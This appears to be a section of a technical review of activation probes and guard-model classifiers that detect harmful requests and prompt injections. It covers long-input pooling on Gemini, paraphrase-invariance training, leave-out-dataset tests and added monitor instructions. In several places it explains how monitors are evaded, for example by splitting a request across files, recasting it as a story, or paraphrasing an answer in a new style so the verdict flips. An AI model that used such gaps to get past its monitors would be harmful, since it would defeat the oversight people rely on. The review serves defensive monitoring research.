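### The comparison on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes in the table below only on short inputs, except for one attention probe that they also trained on long inputs. For each design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They also set the thresholds on validation data, which contained no long inputs.

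The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To build them, the researchers took coding requests from real users, had Gemini name related GitHub repositories, and placed those repositories' code before or after the request. They built the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall test error |
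|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention, long inputs in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| Rolling window (the "selected" probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Exponential moving average, linear probe | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 38.14% |
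| Attention in training, maximum at deployment | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 21.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |

Adding long inputs to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short inputs. Both flagged slightly more than 1% of the harmless long prompts. All the classifiers had similar miss rates on short attacks, between 8% and 16%, so a test on short inputs would have revealed little about how much they differed on long ones.

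Changing the pooling rule can also change a probe's errors substantially, even when the training method stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes with attention pooling, then used the maximum at deployment. These probes missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. When the same probes kept attention pooling at deployment, almost all their errors were misses. The researchers set a threshold for each version on short data, so these figures reflect the threshold as well as the pooling rule.

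The maximum-pooled probes' false alarm rates only roughly match the calculation above. The version in the table without extra heads flagged 0.3% of harmless short prompts and 7.76% of long ones. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens and all tokens were equally and independently likely to cause a false alarm, the rate on prompts 900 times as long would be 93%. High scores on harmless text therefore probably cluster in certain prompts, which makes the maximum less error-prone on long inputs than the independence formula implies. With 20 heads, the rate on long prompts was 82.14%. Each extra head adds another maximum that can cause a false alarm, but chance may also explain part of the difference, because test error varied widely among copies of the maximum-pooled designs with different starting weights.

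Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks. Yet in the passage that introduces maximum pooling, they write that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering" on long inputs, meaning too many false alarms. They also write there that taking the maximum prevents dilution of the signal, but dilution would cause misses, not false alarms. The advantage of the rolling-window probe did not depend on one choice of threshold. When they chose thresholds with a lower weight on missed attacks, the attention probe missed 92.21% of the long attacks and the rolling-window probe 9.96%, with false positive rates on long prompts of 0.00% and 0.37%.

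The published miss rates don't show whether the attention probe ranked long inputs poorly or only used the wrong threshold for them. It may have scored long attacks higher than harmless long prompts, with both below a threshold that suited short inputs. Input length can be measured directly, so a developer could set a separate threshold for long prompts using a few hundred labelled long examples and no further training. Kramár and colleagues don't report this test or the AUROC on long inputs, so the pooling may have destroyed less information than the figure of 87.88% suggests.

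The overall test error is a weighted average of nine error rates, including those for multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic have so much weight that the attention probe trained on short inputs had an overall error of only 3.53%, even though it missed most long attacks. The published averages match the individual error rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2, but the formula in the text gives it a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, the overall error would be about 7.3% for that probe, 3.9% for the attention probe trained on long inputs and 4.2% for the rolling-window probe, which leaves their order unchanged.

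### The cost of long training examples

Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Training requires the activations of every token, and for inputs of up to a million tokens these did not fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues had to build a system that moved data in and out of memory during training.

The extra cost matters more when a developer trains many probes. Training a single final probe costs little, so a 22-fold increase may still be affordable. However, the researchers trained 100 copies of each design and used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. At that scale, a 22-fold increase could make the search impractical.

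The two approaches take about the same amount of computation at deployment. An attention probe seems to need all the tokens at once, but it can update its result as each token arrives. For each head it stores the current weighted average A and the sum Z of the weights so far. When a token with weight exp(a) and score s arrives, the probe computes

Z_new = Z + exp(a)

A_new = A + (exp(a) / Z_new) × (s − A)

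A probe can discard each token's activation after scoring it. A rolling-window probe has to store the last ten scores and the highest window average so far. The choice between the two approaches therefore hardly affects the compute and memory needed to run the probe.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The long attacks suit the maximum and the rolling window because each attack keeps a short harmful request intact in one place, surrounded by unrelated code. A few neighbouring tokens can reveal such a request, which is the case both pooling rules handle best. An attacker could instead spread the request over a long document, with one harmless-looking step in each of several files. No single window would then contain the whole plan, although later activations might still reflect it.

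The tests on multi-turn conversations are closer to that situation, and the rolling window had only a small advantage in them. The attacks in these tests begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of them, compared with 29% for the attention probe trained on long inputs and 36% for the one trained on short inputs. The exponential moving average missed only 5% but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The training set contained just 41 attacks of this kind, which may explain some of these errors.

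Harmful requests were even harder to detect when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them as stories in which the request was a natural part of the plot. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of these attacks, and the two attention probes missed 36% and 43%. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, missed 21%. Pooling addresses the number of tokens around a request, but it gives no protection if the request's own tokens no longer score high, so robustness to rewording has to come from the scores that are pooled.

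The samples were also small. Kramár and colleagues discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the original short request also appeared in the training data. This was sensible, since the probes could otherwise have recognized those requests. Almost every published miss rate on long attacks is a multiple of 1/231, which suggests that the final test used 231 of them. The rolling-window probe's 3.03% miss rate would then be seven attacks, and the 1.34% for the probe trained on long inputs would be about three. A difference of four attacks could easily be due to chance.

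To estimate the uncertainty from random starting weights, the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of 100 trained copies from their results and again selected the best copy in each set. The rolling-window probe had a lower overall error than the attention probe trained on short inputs in over 99.6% of these comparisons. It had a lower overall error than the best design from AlphaEvolve in only 51%. The researchers did not report such a comparison with the attention probe trained on long inputs. These results are strong evidence that better pooling helps a probe trained on short inputs, but they are not enough to rank pooling against training on long inputs.

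AlphaEvolve's design also depended on long data more than its final training suggests. After training only on short inputs, the design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. But during the search, AlphaEvolve received feedback based partly on errors on long inputs, so long examples had influenced the design's structure before the researchers retrained it on short data. The human designers of the rolling-window probe also knew they had to solve the problem of long inputs. Neither case shows that built-in pooling protects against a change that nobody anticipated.

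Nobody trained the rolling-window probe on long inputs. The comparison includes probes with weak pooling trained on short or long inputs, but probes with better pooling trained only on short ones. It therefore can't show whether better pooling and long training fix different errors or the same ones. Combining them might reduce the false alarms that remain when a probe takes a maximum over hundreds of thousands of windows.

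All of these results concern requests for help with cyberattacks, in activations from the middle layer of one language model. Kramár's probes used the residual stream, the running total that a model passes from layer to layer, so their ranking of pooling rules may not carry over to other activations. In tests on harmful chemistry, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on the outputs of the individual components that add to the residual stream scored 7 to 12% higher than probes on the stream itself, on a logarithmic version of AUROC. The gains were largest with sliding-window and softmax pooling.

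For comparison, the prompted language models have no pooling step designed for long inputs, so they rely on what they learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% of them, though only 11.37% of short ones. Broad training can therefore produce a classifier that works on very long inputs, but it did not do so reliably even within one family of models.

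### Labels that depend on the whole input

The maximum works well when a few tokens determine the label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studies a label that often depends on more tokens. A conversation, harmful or not, counts as "high-stakes" if it indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as in some requests for medical or financial advice.

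They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, using conversations written by GPT-4o. They removed examples in which individual words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. They tested the probes on data from six other datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and exchanges in which a model uses tools.

Attention, mean and softmax pooling performed best. In softmax pooling, the weight of each token grows with its own score, so the probe doesn't learn separate weights. Attention was slightly ahead on the development data, where its average AUROC exceeded 0.95, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Max pooling and a rolling window of 40 tokens did worse on most datasets, but came close to the best probes on a medical dataset. A probe that read only the last token did badly throughout.

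McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the label often depends on every token in the conversation, and that in the medical data it may depend on specific words. "Should I double the dose?" is a high-stakes question about a heart drug but not about houseplant fertilizer, and the words that identify the substance may be several sentences away. This explanation fits the results, though the activations of later tokens contain some of the earlier context. McKenzie and colleagues did not test it by moving or deleting the relevant words.

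These results are compatible with those from Gemini because the tests varied different things. McKenzie and colleagues changed the source and subject of the conversations but did not pad them with irrelevant text. The mean is a reasonable pooling rule if most of the text is relevant, but a poor one if there are 20 relevant tokens among 900,000 others. A developer who relied on McKenzie and colleagues' tests would probably choose attention, but attention missed 88% of the long attacks when Kramár's team trained it on short inputs.

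Kramár and colleagues found the same preference when input length did not change. They tested their designs on other classification tasks, such as recognizing true statements and moral violations, using activations from the open model Gemma-2 9B and training and test data from the same source. Attention pooling tied for the highest median AUROC, at about 0.98, and the rolling window and the maximum scored slightly lower. Built-in emphasis on a few tokens therefore reduced performance slightly under familiar conditions but improved it greatly under the change in length it was designed for.

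AUROC again made the classifiers look better than they would be in deployment. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets, which were closer to deployment conditions, noticeably improved the probes without any change to the pooling rule. The original synthetic training data still helped when 256 such examples were added.

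### When learned pooling has too little data

Attention pooling has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, and this can fail with a small training set. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did best with few training examples, while attention and softmax pooling needed a minimum amount of data to overtake it.

Bakker and Louizos (2026) report a larger gap in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They wanted to train a probe on one language model and use it on another. Two models represent the same text with different lists of numbers, so a probe trained on one won't work directly on the other's activations. Bakker and Louizos therefore described each activation by its angles to the activations of 600 reference examples. Every model processes the same examples, so the angles mean roughly the same thing in each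 model.

The probes were trained to detect unsafe answers using 600 prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Averaging the angles over all tokens of the answer consistently worked better than learned attention pooling. One reason was that unsafe answers were scarce, and a probe can reach a low loss by learning mainly from the safe majority, without learning to find the tokens that reveal a violation. Giving the rarer class more weight in training helped the attention probe considerably, but it still performed worse overall.

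Length affected the remaining gap. On BeaverTails, the attention probe was close to the mean for short answers but substantially worse for long ones, even when training and testing used the same language model. On Toxic-chat, however, the gap was largest for medium-length answers. Bakker and Louizos also found that attention and the mean performed about equally well on ordinary activations. They conclude that the problem came from combining attention with the angles and was "not a generic failure" of attention.

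This result gives only limited support to fixed pooling. It shows that a learned rule can perform worse on longer inputs when it has few examples and an unusual input format. The long answers in this test were far shorter than the prompts in the Gemini study, so dilution by hundreds of thousands of tokens was not the cause. Mean pooling did better here but nearly always failed on Kramár's long attacks, so it is hard to recommend either rule without knowing how the signal is spread over the input.

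### Fixed and learned summaries of a score over time

A probe can produce a score after every token instead of one score at the end. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used these sequences of scores, called trajectories, to predict whether a model's final answer would be harmful. The probes read the activations of seven open models as they reasoned, before they answered.

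The researchers produce a trajectory by taking the highest value each feature has reached so far and passing these values to a classifier. These maximums can only rise, but the score can still fall because the classifier may treat a high value of some feature as evidence of safety. An average over all tokens so far would react less to new text as the reasoning grows longer. A score from the latest token alone changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

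For a single prediction from the whole reasoning, pooling over the text mattered far more than the choice between the maximum and the mean. Maximum pooling had an average AUROC of 0.925 and mean pooling 0.913, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone. Both pooling rules beat the last token in all 28 combinations of model and training data, and the maximum beat the mean in 18.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then compared two ways to summarize a trajectory. The first used fixed calculations, such as the average, the highest and last values, the slope and the number of times the score crossed its own mean, and trained a standard classifier to combine them. The second used a small convolutional network, which learned its own features from the trajectory after the researchers stretched or compressed it to 512 points.

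On harmful answers, the learned network did about as well as the fixed features or slightly worse. This comparison was fair, since both methods were trained on one dataset and tested on the others without further training. The fixed features did better at predicting wrong answers in mathematics, but there the researchers used cross-validation on the evaluation data, so the results don't show how either method would work on a new dataset.

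The fixed summary helped most where the original probe had failed to transfer. In 34 of 112 combinations of probe, training data and test data, the maximum-pooled probe had an AUROC below 0.70, and the trajectory features raised it by 0.217 on average. Part of this gain is expected, because a second classifier can correct a probe whose scores run in the wrong direction. For one model, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.307 on a new dataset, well below chance. A classifier on the trajectory features reached 0.802 without training on that dataset and 0.933 with it, so combining fixed features with additional training data again worked best.

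The learned network also had more built-in structure than the comparison suggests. It took scores already produced by maximum pooling, worked on trajectories of a standard length, and pooled its own features by both mean and maximum. The result therefore provides little evidence about a network that must learn to handle length from raw activations.

Most recent comparisons of pooling rules use inputs too short to reproduce the problem seen in Gemini. Chrabąszcz and colleagues limited training inputs to 8,192 tokens, and their detection of harmful answers stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares mean, last-token, attention and rolling-window probes on safety data, but its inputs are at most 1,536 tokens long. At that length, a max-pooled probe with a one-in-a-million chance of error on each token would raise a false alarm on 0.15%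 of harmless inputs, compared with 59% at 900,000 tokens.

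## Wording, style and data source: what training for invariance has achieved

Pooling does not protect against rewording of the harmful passage itself, and paraphrases do not form a group that a classifier could average over. Researchers have therefore tried to train classifiers to ignore wording. They have also tried to make them ignore the data source, meaning the collection an input comes from, with its own topics, authors and formatting.

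### How often a paraphrase changes the verdict

Pinneri and Louizos trained six open guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The models were LLaMA Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) and ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion). Each model reads an assistant's answer and returns a score, which is the probability that the answer is safe. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, wrote the answers and their paraphrases, then judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning.

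The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict at a threshold of 0.5. It therefore resembles the success rate of an attacker who can try every paraphrase, and it rises with the number of paraphrases.

Before training, the flip rate depended strongly on the original score. Across the six guard models, it ranged from 36% to 75% for answers that scored 0.25 or less and from 24% to 83% for scores in the middle. For scores of 0.75 or more, it was below 1%. Confident "safe" labels therefore rarely changed, but at least a third of the answers confidently labelled harmful had a paraphrase that passed as safe. A user can exploit this by asking the assistant to answer in a particular style.

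### Training paraphrases towards a common score

For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, training minimizes the average distance to a common target p̂:

loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

The loss uses no labels, because the target comes from the guard model's own scores. Pinneri and Louizos compared three targets. Two were the mean and the median. The third depends on whether the scores are skewed. To compute it, they convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), find the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, and calculate

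skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest (positive skewness), the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, the target is a high score, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.95. The mean is 0.42 and the median is 0.20. The skewness is 0.73, so the third target is the 25th percentile, 0.15. Training towards the mean would raise the three lowest scores almost to the threshold, while training towards 0.15 would mainly lower the two highest.

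The mean often produced the lowest flip rates. In the middle group of scores, it reduced the average rate to 14% for the larger guard models and 3% for the smaller ones, compared with 29% and 32% for the skew-adjusted target. But it did this partly by raising scores overall, which can lower flip rates because a guard model that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. Some guard models no longer gave any answer a confident "unsafe".

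The flip rates before training suggest a reason for the upward drift. Answers that looked harmful often had a paraphrase with a high score, so averaging raised the target for those sets. Averaging hardly lowered the target for answers that looked safe, because their paraphrases rarely had low scores. The loss can't correct the drift because it is zero whenever the scores in a set agree, whatever their value, and training keeps recomputing the target from the latest scores. This explanation fits the published figures, but Pinneri and Louizos did not test it.

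On BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, training towards the mean lowered accuracy by 0.7% on the larger guard models and 1.3% on the smaller ones, compared with before training. Training towards the skew-adjusted target raised accuracy by 2.8% on the larger models and 2.4% on the smaller ones.

### Flip rates and accuracy after training

Pinneri and Louizos report that training with the skew-adjusted target reduced the average flip rate by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9%. This average gives equal weight to the three score groups, so training can change it by moving answers from one group to another. In the same paper, temperature scaling reduced the average from 36.1% to 21.1% without changing any verdicts. Temperature scaling divides each score's log-odds by a constant, which moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71,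 so a confidently safe answer joins the middle group. Such answers rarely flip, so they lower the middle group's rate.

The table divides the originals only at the threshold, which avoids the problem of the middle group. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Guard model | Flip rate, original rated unsafe | Flip rate, original rated safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
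| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

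Among originals that the guard model rated unsafe, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45%. Among originals rated safe, it rose in five of the six guard models. If 95% of originals were rated safe both before and after training, the overall flip rate would have fallen only from 4.9% to 4.7%. If half were, it would have fallen from 35% to 24%.

The groups may also have changed in size. For LLaMA Guard 1B, the smallest counts that match the published percentages are 31 flips among 39 originals rated unsafe before training, and 32 among 87 after. If these are the real counts, the number of flips barely changed, and the rate fell because the guard model rated more originals unsafe. But the real counts could be multiples of these.

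The accuracy figures are better evidence that training helped, because BeaverTails is a different data source from ToxiGen. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, from which Pinneri and Louizos infer that the guard models learned better internal representations. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also improves if a guard model that had called too many answers safe becomes stricter. The results fit this simpler explanation, since accuracy rose with the skew-adjusted target, which leans towards "unsafe", and fell with the mean, which pushed scores towards "safe". Comparing AUROC before and after training would help to separate the two explanations, because a uniform shift of all scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

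A flip rate means little without an accuracy figure, because a model can give consistent answers that are often wrong. The trained 2B version of ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate of the six guard models (6.5%, averaged over the three score groups), but its accuracy was 49%.

### Styles left out of training

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guard models on paraphrases in four styles left out of training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic, and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains in robustness generalize. The table gives the flip rates before and after training.

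| Guard model | Original confidently unsafe | Original in the middle | Original confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 84.85% → 27.27% | 91.30% → 82.26% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 58.33% → 37.04% | 84.21% → 74.58% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.27% → 16.67% | 88.08% → 78.39% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.00% → 16.67% | 68.94% → 72.03% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
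| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% → 25.00% | 90.70% → 56.34% | 11.52% → 10.18% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% → 18.18% | 84.44% → 55.96% | 9.69% → 3.97% |

Fourteen of the 18 cells improved and four became worse. Three of those four are in the column for originals that the guard model confidently called safe, where training improved only half of the cells. The largest increase was for Granite Guardian 8B, from 18.90% to 26.85%. If the original verdicts were right, a harmless answer in pirate talk or legal prose would now cause a false alarm more often.

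In the last column, ordinary paraphrases flipped a confident "safe" for fewer than 1% of originals. The four new styles flipped it for an average of 18% before training on ordinary paraphrases and 16% after, so the training did very little to reduce these flips.

The first column improves more, from an average of 48% to 23%, but this difference may be based on very few answers. Granite Guardian 8B's figures of 20.00% and 16.67% match one flip among five originals and one flip among six.

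The four styles were absent from training, but the test material was otherwise familiar, so the results apply only to new styles in that kind of material. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that their training and test paraphrases may share stylistic traits, and they recommend also testing on paraphrases written by people.

### Which sentences count as paraphrases

Training for invariance to wording needs a rule for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos asked Qwen to judge each pair, and checked its judgements against people's similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs. They counted a pair as equivalent if its rating was at least 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold that allows minor differences.

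Qwen accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 met the standard (64% precision). Most of the other 108 were near misses, since only 18 had ratings below 0.60. The paper's main text reports a precision of over 90%, which fits either counting pairs rated 0.60 or higher as correct or using a much stricter filter. If Qwen accepts a pair only when it assigns a probability of at least 0.98 to "yes", precision rises to 92%, but it finds only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

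The filter may have worked better on the real training data than on the test pairs. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while most paraphrases that a language model writes on request should be faithful. Qwen accepted 57% of the equivalent test pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of the training paraphrases were faithful, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 96%. But Qwen had written those paraphrases itself, and it may have overlooked its own mistakes more often than those of other writers.

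In one of the paper's examples, this filter failed to remove a paraphrase that changed the meaning of the original answer. The original, "Don't let anyone in," excludes everyone, while the paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access," excludes only people without permission and is ordinary security advice. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B scored them 0.21 and 0.90, classifying the original as unsafe and the paraphrase as safe. Training brought the scores closer together, as intended, to 0.12 and 0.44, but the model now classifies the security advice as unsafe.

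### Leaving out a whole data source

Testing on a new data source changes wording, topic, format and length together, without anyone having to decide which sentences are equivalent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested linear probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training), and instructions hidden in emails or tool results.

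Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. He then merged two closely related datasets, left one dataset at a time out of training, and tested the probe on it. The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from at least 0.998 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

Part of the fall may come from how it was measured. Fomin uses a separate probe for each left-out dataset and pools the probes' scores before computing the AUROC. A score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, and such differences lower the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On jayavibhav, a collection of prompt injections, accuracy on new prompts was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the collection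 and 69.1% when it included none.

A probe could often predict the label from a dataset's format alone, because six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Emails from the energy company Enron, for example, were always harmless. In a separate test, a linear classifier identified the correct dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including:

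- training features from which a second classifier can't tell the dataset
- giving some training examples more weight
- balancing the two classes
- projecting out the directions that identify the dataset.

None of the methods came close to restoring the lost performance. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The largest loss came from projection, which removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Projection raised accuracy on one left-out dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin found that the directions that identify the dataset partly overlap with the direction of harm, which would explain the loss.

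The shortcuts may still not be the main cause of the fall. In one model, Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on the dataset. Switching them off changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated.

Even with one dataset left out, the probe's training data usually included similar attacks, which may be why results varied so much between datasets. Accuracy on one dataset, safeguard, fell only 1.2 points, perhaps because the remaining data included similar prompts. Fomin warns that leaving out a dataset understates the problem when several datasets were built in similar ways. Results also depended on the model being probed. With InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of the left-out attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

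A left-out dataset is also fixed in advance, so success on it does not imply robustness against an attacker who keeps adapting. Fomin contrasts his test with work such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which uses red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) to improve robustness against the worst attacks. A classifier needs to be tested both on left-out datasets and by red-teaming.

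### Adding an instruction after the input

A guard model's results also depend on how its own instructions are worded. When Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four differently worded instructions for judging prompts, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden attacks. With the wording that caught 93%, it also flagged 19% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% for the wording that caught 11%.

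In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) use this sensitivity to the developer's advantage. After the user's message, their monitor adds a short instruction to begin the reply with "Input is malicious" or "Input is benign". The probe reads the activations at the last token of the instruction, so every input it reads ends in the same words. The system then discards the instruction, and the model answers the user as usual.

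They tested probes on three models with nine malicious datasets, always leaving the test dataset out of training. To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they also tried a version with the meaningless classes "A" and "B", and one that only asked the model to read the message carefully. The table gives the average change relative to a probe without added text, in hundredths for AUROC and in percentage points for detection at a 1% false positive rate.

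| Added text | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Gemma | AUROC: Qwen | Detection: Llama | Detection: Gemma | Detection: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Read carefully" | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
| Classes "A" and "B" | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classes "malicious" and "benign" | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

The meaningless classes improved AUROC about as much as the real ones. But at a 1% false positive rate, naming the real classes raised detection on Llama by a large amount, while naming the meaningless ones lowered it. Even with the best instruction, the probe on Llama caught only 51% of the attacks, up from 31%. These detection rates assume that the developer can find the threshold that gives 1% false positives under the new conditions.

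The added text seems to make attacks from different sources look more alike. On Gemma, David and Fomin computed the direction from harmless to malicious prompts separately for each source. These directions were nearly perpendicular without any added text (average cosine 0.18) but closely aligned with an instruction to classify (0.90). The instruction also improved how well a direction computed from the other sources separated the left-out source from harmless prompts, raising the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. Adding unrelated text instead brought much of this improvement. On Llama and Qwen, the directions already worked well across sources, so there was less to gain.

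In the same experiments on Llama, pooling over all tokens helped about as much as the added instruction. Combining pooling with added text helped more than either alone, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. A probe that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.897 on left-out datasets, and the added instruction raised it to 0.936. Pooling without the instruction gave 0.920 to 0.934, depending on the pooling rule. Pooling with the best added text for each rule gave 0.942 to 0.958.

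None of the test datasets appeared in the probe's training, but several are well-known public benchmarks, so the underlying language models may have been trained on them. All the tests used single chat messages. David and Fomin describe any extension to tool calls, multi-turn conversations, tables or code as conjecture.

### Data sources at increasing distance from training

"Unseen" can mean a new dataset for a familiar task or a different task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases using a framework called ProbeDrift. Its probes estimate uncertainty (how likely a model's answer is to be wrong) rather than detect harm, but they read activations in the same way as safety probes. The framework also separates degrees of distance from the training data that most tests of safety probes combine.

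The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as those with the highest estimated uncertainty are discarded first. A value of 1 means that discarding answers by the probe's estimates works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means that it works no better than discarding answers at random.

The table shows results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks that read activations averaged over the answer. Every row uses the same amount of training data. The last column uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer, so it needs no trained probe.

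| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data and a large one on unfamiliar data. A developer who tested only on the training dataset would have seen two fairly similar probes. The contrast was stronger in Gemma-2-9B, whose middle-layer and final-layer probes scored 0.58 and 0.56 on familiar data, but 0.30 and 0.06 when trained on several datasets from a different task.

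Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than similarity of task. The middle-layer probe did better after training on several datasets from a different task (0.35) than on one dataset from the same task (0.26). On Gemma, the corresponding scores were 0.30 and 0.11. This supports the argument for varied data, but even with it the probe scored well below one trained on the test dataset.

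The model's own probability, which has no trained weights that could depend on a particular dataset, did better than the middle-layer probe in all four shifted tests. But it works only for short answers. On long answers it scored −0.01, no better than chance, and the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data.

Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still worked well, so the activations still contained the information under the new conditions. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. If the same holds for harm, a probe can fail on a new source even though a different probe could succeed on the same activations.

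### What goes with a changed verdict

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, examine detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They altered about 15,000 reasoning traces in ways that should mostly leave the verdict unchanged, such as paraphrasing, translating, or reordering independent steps. They also give a simple account of when a verdict flips. Let m be the distance of a score from the threshold and b the size of the shift that an alteration causes. A flip requires |m| ≤ b. If shifts up and down are equally likely,

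flip rate ≥ ½ · P(|m| ≤ b)

If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, and the shift is half a standard deviation, the flip rate is at least 19%. A high AUROC does not prevent this, because AUROC measures the ranking of all inputs, while the flip rate depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. The formula also helps explain why Pinneri and Louizos found so many flips among answers with mid-range scores.

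Mohammad and colleagues then measured how strongly changes in a trace correlated with a changed verdict. The correlation was 0.234 for changes in content and 0.187 for overlap in vocabulary. The correlation for length, 0.023, was too small to distinguish from zero. These correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether the verdict changed. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, because changing the content of a trace may also change the right verdict.

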